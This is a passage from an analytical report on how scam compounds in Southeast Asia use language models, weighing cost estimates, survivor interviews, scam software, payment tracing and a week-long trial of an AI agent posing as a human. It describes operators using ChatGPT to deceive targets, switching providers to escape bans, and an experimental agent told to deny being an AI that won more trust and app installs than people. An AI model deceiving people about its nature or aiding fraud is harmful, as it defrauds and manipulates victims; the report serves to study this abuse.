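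In one of Herley's examples, the scammer can rank a random viable target above a random non-viable one 90% of the time, 1% of people are viable, and a success gains nine times what a failure costs. The most profitable policy is then to pursue only 34% of the viable targets and 1.3% of the others. The scammer drops the remaining two-thirds of viable targets because finding them would mean talking to too many people who wouldn't pay. If the cost of a conversation falls by nine-tenths and nothing else changes, the same formula gives a best policy of pursuing 82% of the viable targets and 18% of the others. The number of victims rises 2.4 times and profit about 3.5 times. The number of people pursued rises almost twelvefold, so the scammer spends slightly more on conversation.

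A tool can thus produce more victims just by saving time, even if it is no more persuasive. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the illustrative numbers, and the calculation leaves out the closers, accounts and competitors that limit a real operation. Researchers could test one of its predictions with records from the compounds. If language models have greatly reduced the time workers spend on each conversation, operators should be keeping slow and doubtful targets for longer than the three days that the bilingual handbook allowed.

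Cheaper conversation would also make small gangs less likely to run out of money before they find a victim. Herley considers a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The money runs out before the first success 60% of the time. At $2 an attempt, the same budget lasts for 5,000 tries and the chance of failure drops below 1%. Lower costs would also weaken Herley's proposed defense of flooding scammers with fake victims, because wasted effort hurts them much less when it costs a few cents.

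### Whether captives are cheaper than a model

How much a model saves a syndicate on conversation depends on what the syndicate pays for it now. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than API access. The researchers give no prices and do not say how many insiders held this view or whether any had seen financial accounts. Published figures allow a rough check of the claim.

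API providers charge by the token, a unit of text that can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark (DeepSeek, *Models & Pricing*). Most of the bill is for text the model reads, because the software normally resends the persona, the instructions and the earlier conversation with every request. The experimental agent that Gressel and colleagues built received its backstory and instructions, a summary of each previous day, the last 20 messages and any that had arrived since, and it wrote messages of 10 to 30 words.

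A long conversation on that pattern might run for 30 days with 50 messages a day, half of them from the persona, which makes 750 replies. For each reply, the model might read 5,000 tokens: 1,500 for the persona and instructions, an average of 2,000 for the daily summaries, and 1,500 for recent messages. If it writes 100 tokens per reply, the whole conversation uses 3.75 million input tokens and 75,000 output tokens. These quantities are all illustrative assumptions.

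The table applies current prices to them, along with one price from 2025. Prices for the two GPT models are the standard rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, as of November 2026. The off-peak price of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which doubles at peak hours, comes from a blog post by the AI vendor Yotta Labs (2026). In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) report the 2025 price, which they paid for Kimi K2, then one of the most advanced open-weight models. The last column assumes that one operator handles 40 such conversations at once.

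| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One long conversation | 40 conversations for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 / $40.00 | $33.00 | $1,320 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 / $10.00 | $8.25 | $330 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | $0.60 / $2.50 | $2.44 | $98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.61 | $24 |

The cost estimate can be checked against a real deployment. For seven weeks in 2025, Spokoyny and colleagues used language models to play potential victims in text conversations with suspected scammers. The models cost about $2 a day at peak usage, so the total was at most about $98 for the 10,480 messages sent on the victims' side, or just under one cent each. The table's estimate for Kimi K2 is a third of a cent per reply, which may be somewhat low but is in the right range. The example also assumes a conversation of 1,500 messages, much longer than any of theirs.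 Among conversations that got past the first few exchanges, the average was 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest was 487 messages over 46 days.

Amerhauser and Thill report that workers who are paid at all earn $300 to $700 a month. Suppose a worker earns $500 and costs another $200 in upkeep, meaning food, lodging and guarding. At 70 hours a week, which one worker reported, the total of $700 is about $2.30 an hour. Unpaid captives can cost as much, because compounds in Cambodia have reportedly sold workers to one another for $1,000 to $15,000. A captive bought for $6,000 and kept for a year costs $500 a month, or $700 with upkeep. The cheapest worker is an unpaid captive who answered a false advertisement and cost almost nothing to recruit, at perhaps $200 a month. The upkeep figure, the purchase price and the length of stay are again illustrative.

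For a worker who costs $700, the insiders' claim holds only with the most expensive model in the table. GPT-6.2 Sol costs less than half as much as that worker, and DeepSeek's model costs about a thirtieth as much. Sol costs more than the $200 captive, but DeepSeek's model is still far cheaper, as Kimi K2 was in 2025. Even these figures favor labor, because they assume one worker can handle 40 such conversations, which would require a reply every 36 seconds for ten hours a day, seven days a week. As a statement about API bills, the insiders' claim looks wrong at today's prices and was already doubtful by mid-2025.

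The insiders may have been counting more than the API bill. An agent that can pass as a person needs software to time its messages, keep summaries and restart stalled conversations, and some of those steps require further requests to a model. Tripling the requests would raise the monthly cost of Sol to $990, more than the worker costs, but that of DeepSeek's model to only $73. Engineers can add more. If building and maintaining the system costs an illustrative $10,000 a month, that adds $38 for each of the 261 operators in a division like the one in Myanmar, but $1,000 each in a gang of ten. People would also still have to watch the conversations. In the deployment by Spokoyny and colleagues, a human had to check each conversation after every ten messages from the scammer and approve every selfie and move to another app.

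A syndicate that already holds its workers also saves less by replacing them, because it can recover what it paid for them only by selling them on or collecting ransoms. Amerhauser and Thill found reports of ransoms from $3,000 to $100,000, so a captive can bring in money without defrauding anyone. A syndicate therefore has more reason to use workers in an established compound than at a new site, where each worker adds to what it spends on rent, guards and bribes. One armed group charged a tax of about $248 per worker in Shwe Kokko in 2024, and a trafficking victim at O'Smach said the manager there paid the local police $30,000 a month.

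Syndicates can also keep their operators and give them a model, in which case they pay for the API on top of wages. If the model doubles an operator's speed, the operator can handle 80 conversations, which saves the $700 wage of a second worker. Sol would cost $660 for all 80 conversations, so the syndicate would gain only $40. DeepSeek's model would cost $49, for a gain of $651. If OpenAI refused to serve such an operator, the syndicate could switch to a substitute at less than a tenth of the price and would lose only the value of Sol's better writing.

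Low prices may have their largest effect on the choice of targets. If a syndicate spends $700 a month on labor for 40 conversations, each conversation costs $17.50. If a victim pays $5,000, then by Herley's condition, pursuing everyone who replies is profitable only when at least one in 286 pays. At 61 cents a conversation, it is profitable when about one in 8,200 pays.

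## What people from inside the compounds say about AI use

In late 2024, Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in their interviews with people who had worked in scam compounds. All 34 insiders they asked described daily use of ChatGPT. Thirty mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. Insiders also described strict orders to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance.

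Operators still worked by hand, pasting text into ChatGPT and copying the answer into the chat with the target. Gressel and colleagues call a kind of AI use "routine" if at least 75% of the 34 insiders described it, and "emerging" if fewer than 35% did. Help with language was routine, mainly for polishing the tone of messages, translating, and drafting replies from the chat history. A few automation pilots were emerging. Face-swapping for video calls was also routine, but it doesn't depend on a language model.

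### What changed for the operator

Operators who wrote a clumsy sentence used to send it anyway, look for a better one in the script, or ask the team leader. With ChatGPT, they could have the draft rewritten to sound like, for example, an upper-class professional.

ChatGPT helped even workers who already knew the target's language. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, describes the four months he spent in the KK Park compound after accepting a customer service job in Bangkok. He worked in a room with hundreds of other forced laborers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT. He found American real estate agents through property websites and posed as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency. English is an official language in Kenya, so he probably had little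 need of translation, but ChatGPT gave him the local expressions he needed to sound like a rancher. Otherwise he would have had to rely on the script for them.

Reuters could not verify every detail of his account. HAART Kenya, an anti-trafficking group that helped rescue him, confirmed that he was among several Kenyans who got out of scam compounds in 2025. The outline of his story also matched what about a dozen other forced laborers had told Reuters.

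Operators had previously relied on a program such as Google Translate or on a colleague who spoke the language. They now used ChatGPT to write in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Gressel and colleagues describe the results as native-level but report no test of their quality. The insider who found ChatGPT much better than Google Translate spoke no English and could judge only by how targets reacted. Scammers also kept using the older programs. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists Google Translate and DeepL alongside ChatGPT among their translation tools.

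Using language models to draft replies probably changed the work most, because a script can't anticipate everything a target might write. Operators used to search for a prepared answer, ask for help or make something up. With a model, they could paste in the target's last messages, or the whole conversation, and get a suitable reply. When real estate agents questioned Okindo about cryptocurrency or the housing market in a particular American community, he copied their questions into ChatGPT. He could have found much of the same information with a web search, but he would have had to read it and reword it as a rancher would while the agent waited. His bosses still handed out scripts with a week's day-by-day schedule for when to discuss properties and when to bring up crypto, and he used ChatGPT for whatever came up in between.

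The pilots went further, and in some of them a model wrote many versions of the opening "wrong number" text. That saves little labor, since pasting the same greeting already took almost no effort. One insider said that bots sent the greetings and people took over once a target replied, but bulk messaging doesn't require a language model. In other pilots, managers collected prompts that had worked well and distributed them, much as they had always distributed scripts.

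Pilots in which a model generated replies to several targets at once came closest to replacing workers. Operators had long kept many conversations going by switching between them and writing or pasting each message. In the pilots, they presumably spent less time writing and more time checking the model's replies. Koorimannil, who worked with AI-based software, told AP that "everyone is a robot there".

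### How much weight the interviews can bear

*Every Scammer in the Compound Now Uses ChatGPT* (2025), a post on the industry blog Frank on Fraud, generalized from the 34 interviews to 100% of the workers in fraud operations. The interviews support a much weaker claim. If the 34 had been a random sample, the fact that all of them used ChatGPT would show with 95% confidence that at least 92% of workers did (if 92% used it, the chance that all 34 did would be about 5%). But workers in the same company follow the same orders, so interviewing ten of them gives little more evidence than interviewing one. Gressel and colleagues do not report how many companies or compounds the 34 came from. If they came from five companies, and in each either everybody used ChatGPT or nobody did, the same calculation would show only that at least 55% of companies used it.

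The sample was also not random. Recruiting through aid groups probably overrepresents large compounds with captive workers and underrepresents small gangs with paid staff.

The researchers had also rewritten their questions to ask about AI, and interviewees who noticed this interest may have exaggerated AI's importance. Still, the interviewees don't seem to have agreed with everything. Four did not report using a VPN, and at most 11 described any of the pilots.

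The bands are so wide that "routine" could mean anywhere from 26 to all 34 people, and "emerging" anywhere from one to 11. Gressel and colleagues chose them to avoid false precision, which is sensible when the only record is handwritten or typed notes. But they applied each band to a whole category of uses. The language category includes "early API pilots", which can hardly have been routine, so the 75% may not hold for every practice in it. Perhaps nearly everybody translated with ChatGPT and far fewer pasted in whole conversations.

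Testimony about "AI" often concerns deepfaked faces, too. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Scam Compound Trafficking Victim to Cybercrime Whistleblower* reports that Mohammad Muzahir, a captive in Laos, worked 15-hour shifts and used deepfakes to pose as wealthy women. *South Korea brings home 73 scam suspects from Cambodia* (Connor, 2026) reports that the suspects flown home in January 2026 included members of a romance scam ring accused of using deepfake technology to steal 12 billion won. Neither case shows whether people or language models wrote the messages.

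Court cases have added little on that question. In April 2026 a Seoul court announced sentences for six members of a ring in Sihanoukville that took payments from Korean restaurants and distributors. Asia Business Daily's *Based in Cambodia, Six Members of "No-Show Fraud" Ring Sentenced to Prison* describes the ring's ranks of primary counselors, secondary counselors and team leaders. Prosecutors in such cases have to prove who deceived the victims and where the money went, but they seldom need to establish which software was used to write a message. In an American case, bosses still valued human language skills, at least for telephone work. Dinan (2026) reported that they sought recruits with American accents and offered up to $1,100 a month plus commission.

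Clear testimony that a compound did without AI is hard to find. Survivors who don't mention AI may still have used it, since people describing how they were recruited, held and put to work have no particular reason to bring up a program they used to polish their writing. More than two dozen former workers from Indonesia, Uganda, Ghana and Sierra Leone told reporters for NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026) about false job offers, captivity and strict quotas. In Humanity Research Consultancy's *Kuala Lumpur Was Just the Beginning*, a Kenyan survivor recalls supervisors sending scripts, targets and instructions through Telegram channels.

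The accounts are also becoming outdated. Former workers can describe only the time before they got out, and Okindo left KK Park in April 2025. C4ADS (2026), which had interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, reported in February that software companies had built leading AI models into the scammers' own tools. That could eliminate much of the copying and pasting. Operators' uses for the models seem to have changed less. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a banned network, probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that had used the company's models to support fake personas and to write and translate messages to targets.

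### Why everyone can use it and gain little

Everybody will take up a free tool that saves even a little effort, particularly where managers beat people who fall behind. Suppose that an operator on a 15-hour shift spends a third of it writing, and that ChatGPT saves a quarter of the writing time. Both fractions are invented. The operator gains 75 minutes a day. If supervisors fill that time with extra conversations, the company gets about 9% more of them. Its takings will rise by less than 9% if the extra targets are less promising or the senior staff are already busy.

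Because of the handover, low-level workers can seldom see how AI use affects takings. Once everyone in a company uses ChatGPT, even a manager who knows the accounts can't compare workers who use it with workers who don't.

Two witnesses nevertheless credited AI with better results. A Burmese man whom a compound had forced to work as a scammer in 2022 told Reuters that ChatGPT's release that year transformed his job. He could woo dozens of targets at once with AI-generated poems and flirtatious messages, and the writing made victims "trust more in us". His account is especially useful because he did the same job before and after the release. It suggests that ChatGPT helped him both handle more targets and persuade them better. But Reuters doesn't report how many people he had handled earlier or how many more of them paid, and he was presumably also getting better at the work.

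Okindo said that some of the approaches he improvised with ChatGPT worked well enough to draw in people who had already lost money to fraud, but he couldn't know how the same people would have answered a scripted message. His quota doesn't show how many people he persuaded, either. The bosses wanted at least two real estate agents a day to deposit money, and he approached dozens a week. If each worker had to meet that quota seven days a week, someone who approached 60 agents would have had to persuade almost a quarter of them. Most workers probably fell short, and those who did risked beatings and shocks from electric batons.

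### Whether models will replace the operators

No insider reported a model running the whole Line stage alone, and senior staff handled the Sinker stage themselves. Gressel and colleagues nonetheless believe that several developments point to "the inevitability of full automation". Most of the staff do repetitive text work, which a model could do in many languages and without a building that police could raid. Syndicates already employ AI specialists. The existing handover to senior staff is also a point at which a model could pass a target to a person.

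The researchers expect competition to spread automation among the syndicates. Once one raises its margins by automating, they expect others to follow, as companies do in legal industries. They also expect pressure from law enforcement to make captive labor harder to rely on, while API prices fall and more people learn to build AI agents. They report seeing more automation of the Hook and the early part of the Line over the previous year. Even under "full" automation, they expect people to keep handling the Sinker, because it requires improvisation and control of the fake trading platform and the laundering.

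It is plausible that scam operations are moving toward having models handle text conversations, but how fast is much less certain. Gressel and colleagues built an agent that kept up text conversations with volunteers for a week, so it would be hard to argue that models can't do this kind of work. However, the researchers began asking about AI only in late 2024, and they publish no earlier figures to measure a trend against. Even the pilots they found were uncommon.

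Syndicates have built new compounds in Myanmar since the crackdown, so they evidently still expect to need a lot of workers on site. Some of those workers may use AI.

Ransoms and nearly free labor also give syndicates a reason to keep their captives. "It may be that they don't yet feel forced to automate," Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg for *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026).

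The ban on Chinese models could make the insiders' complaint about API costs more reasonable than it first appears. The two cheapest models in the earlier price comparison, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are Chinese. A syndicate that still avoids them and pays for GPT-6.2 Sol would spend more than it costs to keep an unpaid captive. It could avoid surveillance by running an open-weight model itself, but would then need hardware and someone to maintain it.

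In an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the company's investigators also reported that most of the scam activity they had disrupted fitted AI into existing methods. But they can see only what happens on OpenAI's own service, so they would miss an operation that used an open-weight model to automate its conversations.

Automation may come first to gangs that have no captives. Erin West, a former California prosecutor who leads the anti-scam organization Operation Shamrock, told Greenberg that scammers could now do this work in "somebody's two-bedroom apartment". A gang like that would have no trafficked workers for aid groups to rescue, so researchers who rely on survivors could keep hearing about copying and pasting long after other scammers had stopped.

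## What leaked records, software and criminal markets show

For the C4ADS report *Deceptive by Design* (2026), Di Girolamo examined software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had described using, which makes their testimony about AI easier to trust. The research also contributed to AP's *How global scammers use US tech to fleece people* (2026), the investigation with FRONTLINE that published Koorimannil's records. Di Girolamo studied KT Smart Translation and two of the 13 programs and services in the 007TG suite, SCRM Champion and CloudSeven. All three are wrapper software, so people in a compound can use AI models without opening ChatGPT.

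### Inside three programs

Di Girolamo downloaded KT Smart Translation and CloudSeven and unpacked the part of each that runs on the customer's computer. From that code he could tell which AI services each program could contact. He had no access to the vendors' servers, where any records of actual use would be. The makers of SCRM Champion had encrypted its code, so he inferred its functions from its help pages, its advertising and a 2024 notice seeking a freelance engineer to build it. The notice was posted anonymously, apparently by someone connected with 007TG, and it lists what the client wanted, which may differ from the finished program.

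KT Smart Translation works inside 14 social media and messaging platforms. It offers translation by Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and the South Korean service Papago. Together they cover more than 100 languages, but Google Translate alone has covered that many since 2016, so the range of languages doesn't measure what chatbots have added. Di Girolamo describes all four services as powered by large language models. Translation companies have been moving to such models, so "ordinary machine translation" is a less stable baseline than it used to be.

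A more obvious benefit of KT is that operators don't have to copy text between windows. Suppose an operator handles 500 messages in a shift, and copying each one into a translator and back takes 15 seconds (both numbers are invented). Translating inside the chat then saves about two hours. KT would save the same amount of time if it used only Google Translate, because the saving comes from having translation built into the chat. The only benefit from the language model itself is any improvement in tone and accuracy.

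KT also has four chatbots that open beside the conversation. One searches the web, one is Google's Gemini, one takes bug reports and one helps with roleplay. A user describes a profession to the roleplay bot, which stores the description and suggests replies that someone in that profession might give. At KK Park, Okindo posed as a rancher and got similar help by pasting questions into ChatGPT. Di Girolamo's executive summary says that the bot "may allow" scammers to play technical roles, but the body of the study drops the "may". The cautious wording fits his evidence better, because he tried the bot himself but describes no case of a scammer using it.

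The identity of the model behind the roleplay bot is also less certain than he suggests. He installed a trial version and asked the bot what it ran on, and the reply was GPT-4. Chatbots often answer this question incorrectly, and a vendor can write any name into the system prompt. A vendor that advertised a famous model but supplied a cheap one would have a motive to put the famous name there. If the answer was correct, KT's customers were using a model that OpenAI released in 2023, which was well behind the best models on sale when the study came out.

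KT records the chats, and a manager can translate them into Chinese at any time. Previously, a boss who read only Chinese needed a bilingual team leader, or a lot of copying and pasting, to check what a captive was writing in French or Russian. Translation would make it easier to catch workers who cheat on their quotas, as Ivan did at Shunda Park with false phone numbers. It could raise a compound's output through closer supervision, even if it didn't make the messages more persuasive.

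SCRM Champion gathers conversations from 15 platforms on one screen. In January 2025 its makers announced an AI assistant that writes automatic replies and suggests follow-ups. The help pages list the APIs of OpenAI and Dify, a service that connects programs to models from several companies. Di Girolamo could not tell which models the assistant used because of the encryption. The assistant resembles the pilots that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues, in which a model answered several targets at once. Scam operations could evidently buy such a tool instead of building one, but neither the help pages nor the advertising shows how many customers turned it on.

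The hiring notice also asked for a system to track leads, or potential customers. An operator could use it to see whether a colleague had already talked to the same person, and to share the lead with others. That would suit the handover from Line to Sinker. But such a system requires only a database, and Di Girolamo bases his suggestion that AI ran the transfers on the vendor's advertising.

CloudSeven monitors workers. According to its website, it takes screenshots of their desktops at random times, records their hours and gives managers AI-generated reports on their behavior. Its code can contact more than 20 models and model providers, including OpenAI, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and open-weight families such as Llama. The monitoring code is in a separate file, and Di Girolamo could not determine which models, if any, that file uses. But he writes in his executive summary that CloudSeven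 uses these models to produce its reports and also tracks the emotions in targets' replies. In the body of the study, he instead describes emotion tracking as a feature of SCRM Champion.

The list of 20 providers may reflect default settings more than any customer's needs, because developers can use ready-made components that connect to dozens of models. It includes DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models, which insiders said they had strict orders to avoid, and perhaps no scammer ever selected them. The list still matters for the third baseline, the next-best model, because a customer whose software already connects to 20 suppliers loses little when one of them closes an account. SCRM Champion, which does write to targets, can similarly switch suppliers through Dify.

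### Who the software was for

None of these functions is criminal in itself. KT and 007TG sold their products as *chuhai* ("go overseas") software for Chinese businesses entering foreign markets. A shop with customers in ten countries could use much of this software, and AP notes that it has legitimate uses. Alibaba Cloud listed SCRM Champion and CloudSeven on its online marketplace, and in 2024 it signed a memorandum with HiSeven, a Singapore company that was probably 007TG under another name.

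Some details suggest other customers. KT's menus come in about a dozen languages, including Burmese, Sinhala, Amharic, Oromo and Mizo, a language of northeastern India. The menu languages are for staff, since the translator handles their messages to targets. Few Chinese exporters employ salespeople who need menus in Mizo, whereas compounds take workers from dozens of countries. KT also advertised on at least six near-identical websites, where testimonials appeared under photographs taken from unrelated LinkedIn profiles. It claimed to be operated by a Singapore company, but Di Girolamo found no such company in Singapore's register.

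The most direct link to fraud comes from interviews in which scammers said they had used these programs. Di Girolamo does not report how many people he and AP asked about the programs or how many had used each one.

In late 2025 Chinese authorities took over the website of Haiwang SCRM, a product similar to SCRM Champion that they said a criminal group had built. Logs they posted there show that the group had access to SCRM Champion's administration page and had probably tried to knock the program offline. This looks more like an attack on a competitor than a sign that criminals dealt with 007TG, though Di Girolamo raises that possibility. 007TG shut down that December and blamed hackers.

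### One worker's month

Koorimannil used KT for about a month at the Tai Chang compound in Myanmar, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), which summarizes AP's reporting. His records are part of the evidence in an investigation by AP and FRONTLINE, which studied tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photographs. AP reports that the investigation also included interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries.

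He can't have had real conversations with all of the roughly 50,000 targets in his records. If he worked 15 hours a day for 30 days, he would have had to start one every 32 seconds. He chatted with about 100 people at a time and had four days to win each one over. At that rate, he could have spent the full four days on about 750 people, or 1.5% of the targets. Most of the others presumably ignored him or stopped replying after a few messages.

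Bulk-messaging software can send a greeting every half-minute without AI. KT would have helped mainly with the 750 or so longer conversations, with people including a pastry chef in Turkey, a port officer in Argentina and a building painter in Germany. An older translation program could also have handled Turkish, Spanish and German, but copying every message back and forth would have made it very hard to keep up 100 chats.

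Koorimannil said his bosses beat him for poor results, so KT evidently did not guarantee good ones. However, the managers may have demanded more because they had the software. He eventually paid 500,000 rupees ($5,300) for his release. The compound got this money without using a chatbot, and it was more than the average victim's transfer in 2023.

Leaked files are more useful for measuring uplift when their dates are known. *Supplementary Material B. Overview of Scam Manuals*, a table in the University of Luxembourg's research archive, lists manuals that leaked between April and August 2022. ChatGPT was released that November, so these manuals can't have been written with it and belong in the baseline. One of them has 33,263 words and covers inventing a persona, strengthening the relationship and introducing an investment. Researchers could compare such manuals with recent ones to see whether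 the newer ones are shorter or include prompts.

Dated chat logs would be better still. Researchers could use KT's recorded conversations to measure how many targets each worker handled and how long each target kept replying. If they also had similar logs from before 2022, they could estimate task uplift directly, as long as they compared operations of the same kind.

### Money taken by buyers

At AP's request, the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs traced payments for the two sets of tools and found that scammers who had bought them took in tens of millions of dollars. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026), payments between April 2024 and December 2025 linked 007TG to at least four known scam networks, which together received at least $75 million.

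AP's published methodology doesn't explain the tracing, but such work usually relies on the public record of cryptocurrency payments, which identifies wallets by long codes instead of names. An analyst who knows that one wallet belongs to a scam network and another to a software vendor can see that the first paid the second, and can add up everything the network's wallets received.

The $75 million is therefore the networks' income, and they might have defrauded the same victims without the software. The analyst would find the same payments to 007TG and the same total whether the tools had doubled the networks' takings or had no effect. A network with more money can also afford more software, so buyers may have been unusually successful before they bought any.

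The connection to language models is even weaker. Di Girolamo's descriptions of eight of the 13 products in the 007TG suite don't mention AI. These eight include phone numbers, payment cards and tools for running many accounts at once. A network that paid 007TG may have wanted only these products.

The total is also small compared with the State Department's estimate that scams based in Southeast Asia took $12.5 billion from Americans in 2025 alone. But TRM could count only the wallets it had identified, so the tools' customers may have taken much more.

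The payment dates would allow a better test. Suppose a network took in $1 million a month before it first paid 007TG and $1.3 million afterward, while similar networks that never bought the suite went from $1 million to $1.2 million. The software might then explain an extra $100,000 a month, a small part of the $1.3 million that tracing would show the buyer receiving. The shutdown in December 2025 offers another test, since buyers' takings should have fallen if the suite mattered and they had no substitute. But trading on Tudou Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace closely tied to the scam industry, collapsed at about the same time, which could also have reduced takings.

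OpenAI and Google told AP that they had robust programs to stop scammers from abusing their tools. OpenAI also banned three accounts based on AP's information. AP found no evidence that the American companies had broken the law. The number of bans is a poor measure of how many scammers lost access, because a single account can belong to one operator or to a vendor that serves hundreds. Di Girolamo recommends that AI companies verify customers' identities before selling them API access.

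### Counting advertisements and payments

Vendors sell many Chinese-language criminal services on Telegram, in marketplaces like Huione Guarantee. Investigators can count the advertisements there that mention AI, but such a count measures sellers' marketing, and vendors may call older software "AI" because the label attracts customers. KT had at least six websites and 007TG ran at least 13 Telegram channels, so investigators who counted each site and channel separately could record 19 sources for two vendors. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) found that sellers in these marketplaces increasingly link several usernames to one account, which would inflate a count of sellers as well.

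Payments are better evidence of demand, because somebody chose to spend the money. OECD's *AI-Driven Crypto Scams Exploit Pig Butchering and Professional Networks* (2025), a page of news summaries, gives figures from Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company. Chainalysis counted at least $9.9 billion in cryptocurrency going to scams and $375.9 million going to vendors of scam technology. If both figures cover the same period and the same scammers, they spent about four cents on technology for every dollar they took. But the vendor figure doesn't separate AI from everything else the vendors sold.

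TRM has published growth rates that appear to measure AI use itself. *Crypto Crime Hit Record $158B In 2025 As AI Scams Surge* reports TRM's finding that the use of large language models in fraud increased fivefold in 2025. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) reports a far lower TRM figure, which covers all crypto crime and all kinds of AI. Neither rate means much without a starting level, since a fivefold increase could take language models from 1% of schemes to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

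A blockchain records payments and can't show how anyone wrote a message, so TRM must have drawn on other evidence, perhaps victims' reports. That means a scheme enters the count only if somebody notices the AI, and the count can rise just because more people are looking for it. TRM also sells tools for investigating crypto crime, so it benefits when customers think the threat is growing.

The Block also reports that losses from deepfake scams so far in 2026 were 263% higher than the total for all of 2025, or more than three and a half times as high. Deepfakes are fake faces and voices, so those scams need not have involved a language model.

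None of these counts include scammers' use of free AI tools. Okindo and many of his coworkers used the free version of ChatGPT, which involved no advertisement or payment in a criminal market. So the market for AI tools sold to scammers could shrink even as scammers used AI more.

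## Experiments that compare models with people

Payment records can't separate the effect of a language model from other differences between scam operations. Experiments can isolate that effect better, because researchers can have the same people talk to both a model and a person and compare the results. The experiment most like romance baiting is a seven-day trial that Gressel and colleagues ran alongside their interviews. As far as they know, it was the first study of a week-long relationship in which people mistook a language model for a human.

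### Seven days with two partners

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers through a university and its networks. Four took part in a pilot, 32 enrolled in the main study and 22 completed it. Those 22 came from 12 countries, most had a degree, and 14 were women. The researchers told them that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would write to two partners on WhatsApp for a week. One partner was a member of the university's staff and the other was an AI agent, but the participants believed both were human.

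Besides its backstory and daily summaries, the agent had instructions to deny being an AI and software that imitated human texting habits. The staff played similar personas. Both partners followed a seven-day agenda adapted from scam playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversations friendly instead of romantic. Participants had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, by text only. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading platform of a real scam.

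Before learning that one of their two partners was an AI, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about each partner, such as that they could talk freely to the partner or count on the partner to keep promises. The AI scored higher on overall trust (p = 0.007). If participants had trusted both partners equally, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about 7 of every 1,000 such trials. The AI also got 46% of participants (about ten people) to install its app, compared with 18% (about four) for the human partner.

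The overall score averages several scales, and the AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and feelings of connection (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher on reliability, which covered keeping promises and turning up to a meeting, but chance could more easily explain that gap (p = 0.076). People presumably have to find a stranger reliable as well as kind before they send savings to the stranger's trading platform, so the AI's clearest leads are on the part of trust that may matter less for the Sinker.

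Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI and the rest to the human partner. One participant called the AI's companionship "almost addictive", and another praised it as a very good listener. The extra trust may have come as much from the amount of attention as from the quality of the writing. Gressel and colleagues do not report how quickly the staff replied or how many participants each of them handled. A compound can already provide a lot of attention by putting operators on 15-hour shifts, but each operator has to divide it among dozens of targets.

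### Ten people against four

Gressel and colleagues call the difference in app installations significant, but they don't name a statistical test for it in their preprint. The choice of test matters because the two groups contain the same 22 people. Someone who installed both apps, or neither, provides no evidence about which partner was more persuasive. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired yes-or-no outcomes, therefore counts only the people who installed one app and not the other. It tests whether they split more unevenly between the two apps than would be expected by chance.

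The result depends on how many of the four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's:

| Installed both apps | Only the AI's app | Only the human's app | Exact McNemar p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if all four installed both apps. The preprint does not give this overlap, and outsiders can't work it out from the released data, which Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) describe in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* as covering the paper's tests of content filters. A large overlap is plausible, since a person who installs an app for one new acquaintance will probably do it for another. But if the two decisions were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about two people.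 The compliance result is therefore suggestive but weaker than the trust result, for which the researchers compared each participant's two scores directly.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. If all ten would have refused both apps, the compliance rates would fall to 31% and 13%, but the p-values in the table would stay the same because those people would count as ties. Dropouts who had become bored with the AI or suspicious of it would be more of a problem, because some of them might have installed only the human partner's app. Even a few of them would noticeably shrink the gap of six people.

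### Staff and volunteers instead of scammers and victims

The human partners had six hours of training, while a compound's operators may have months of practice, a playbook to paste from and a strong fear of failing. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably have done better than their staff, which would make the AI's lead smaller. But the lead could also be larger, since an exhausted captive with 100 open chats may write worse than a university employee with a few.

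The human partners also worked without a model, unlike the ChatGPT users in the interviews. The trial therefore didn't compare a model working alone with an operator who already has one, which is the choice a syndicate considering automation would face today. It also took place in English among English speakers, so it didn't test translation, which may be a large part of what models do for compounds.

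The app requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app. The AI's persona had mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve the app, so it had already prepared the participant to be asked for a favor. Some participants may also have had more use for a productivity app than for a puzzle app. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping the apps for half of the participants.

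Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a good reason to trust them that real targets don't have. The app was also free. Gressel and colleagues say that the 46% reflects "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss". They also acknowledge that the trial could not test the Hook, the stage when many targets stop replying, because participants were required to spend 15 minutes a day.

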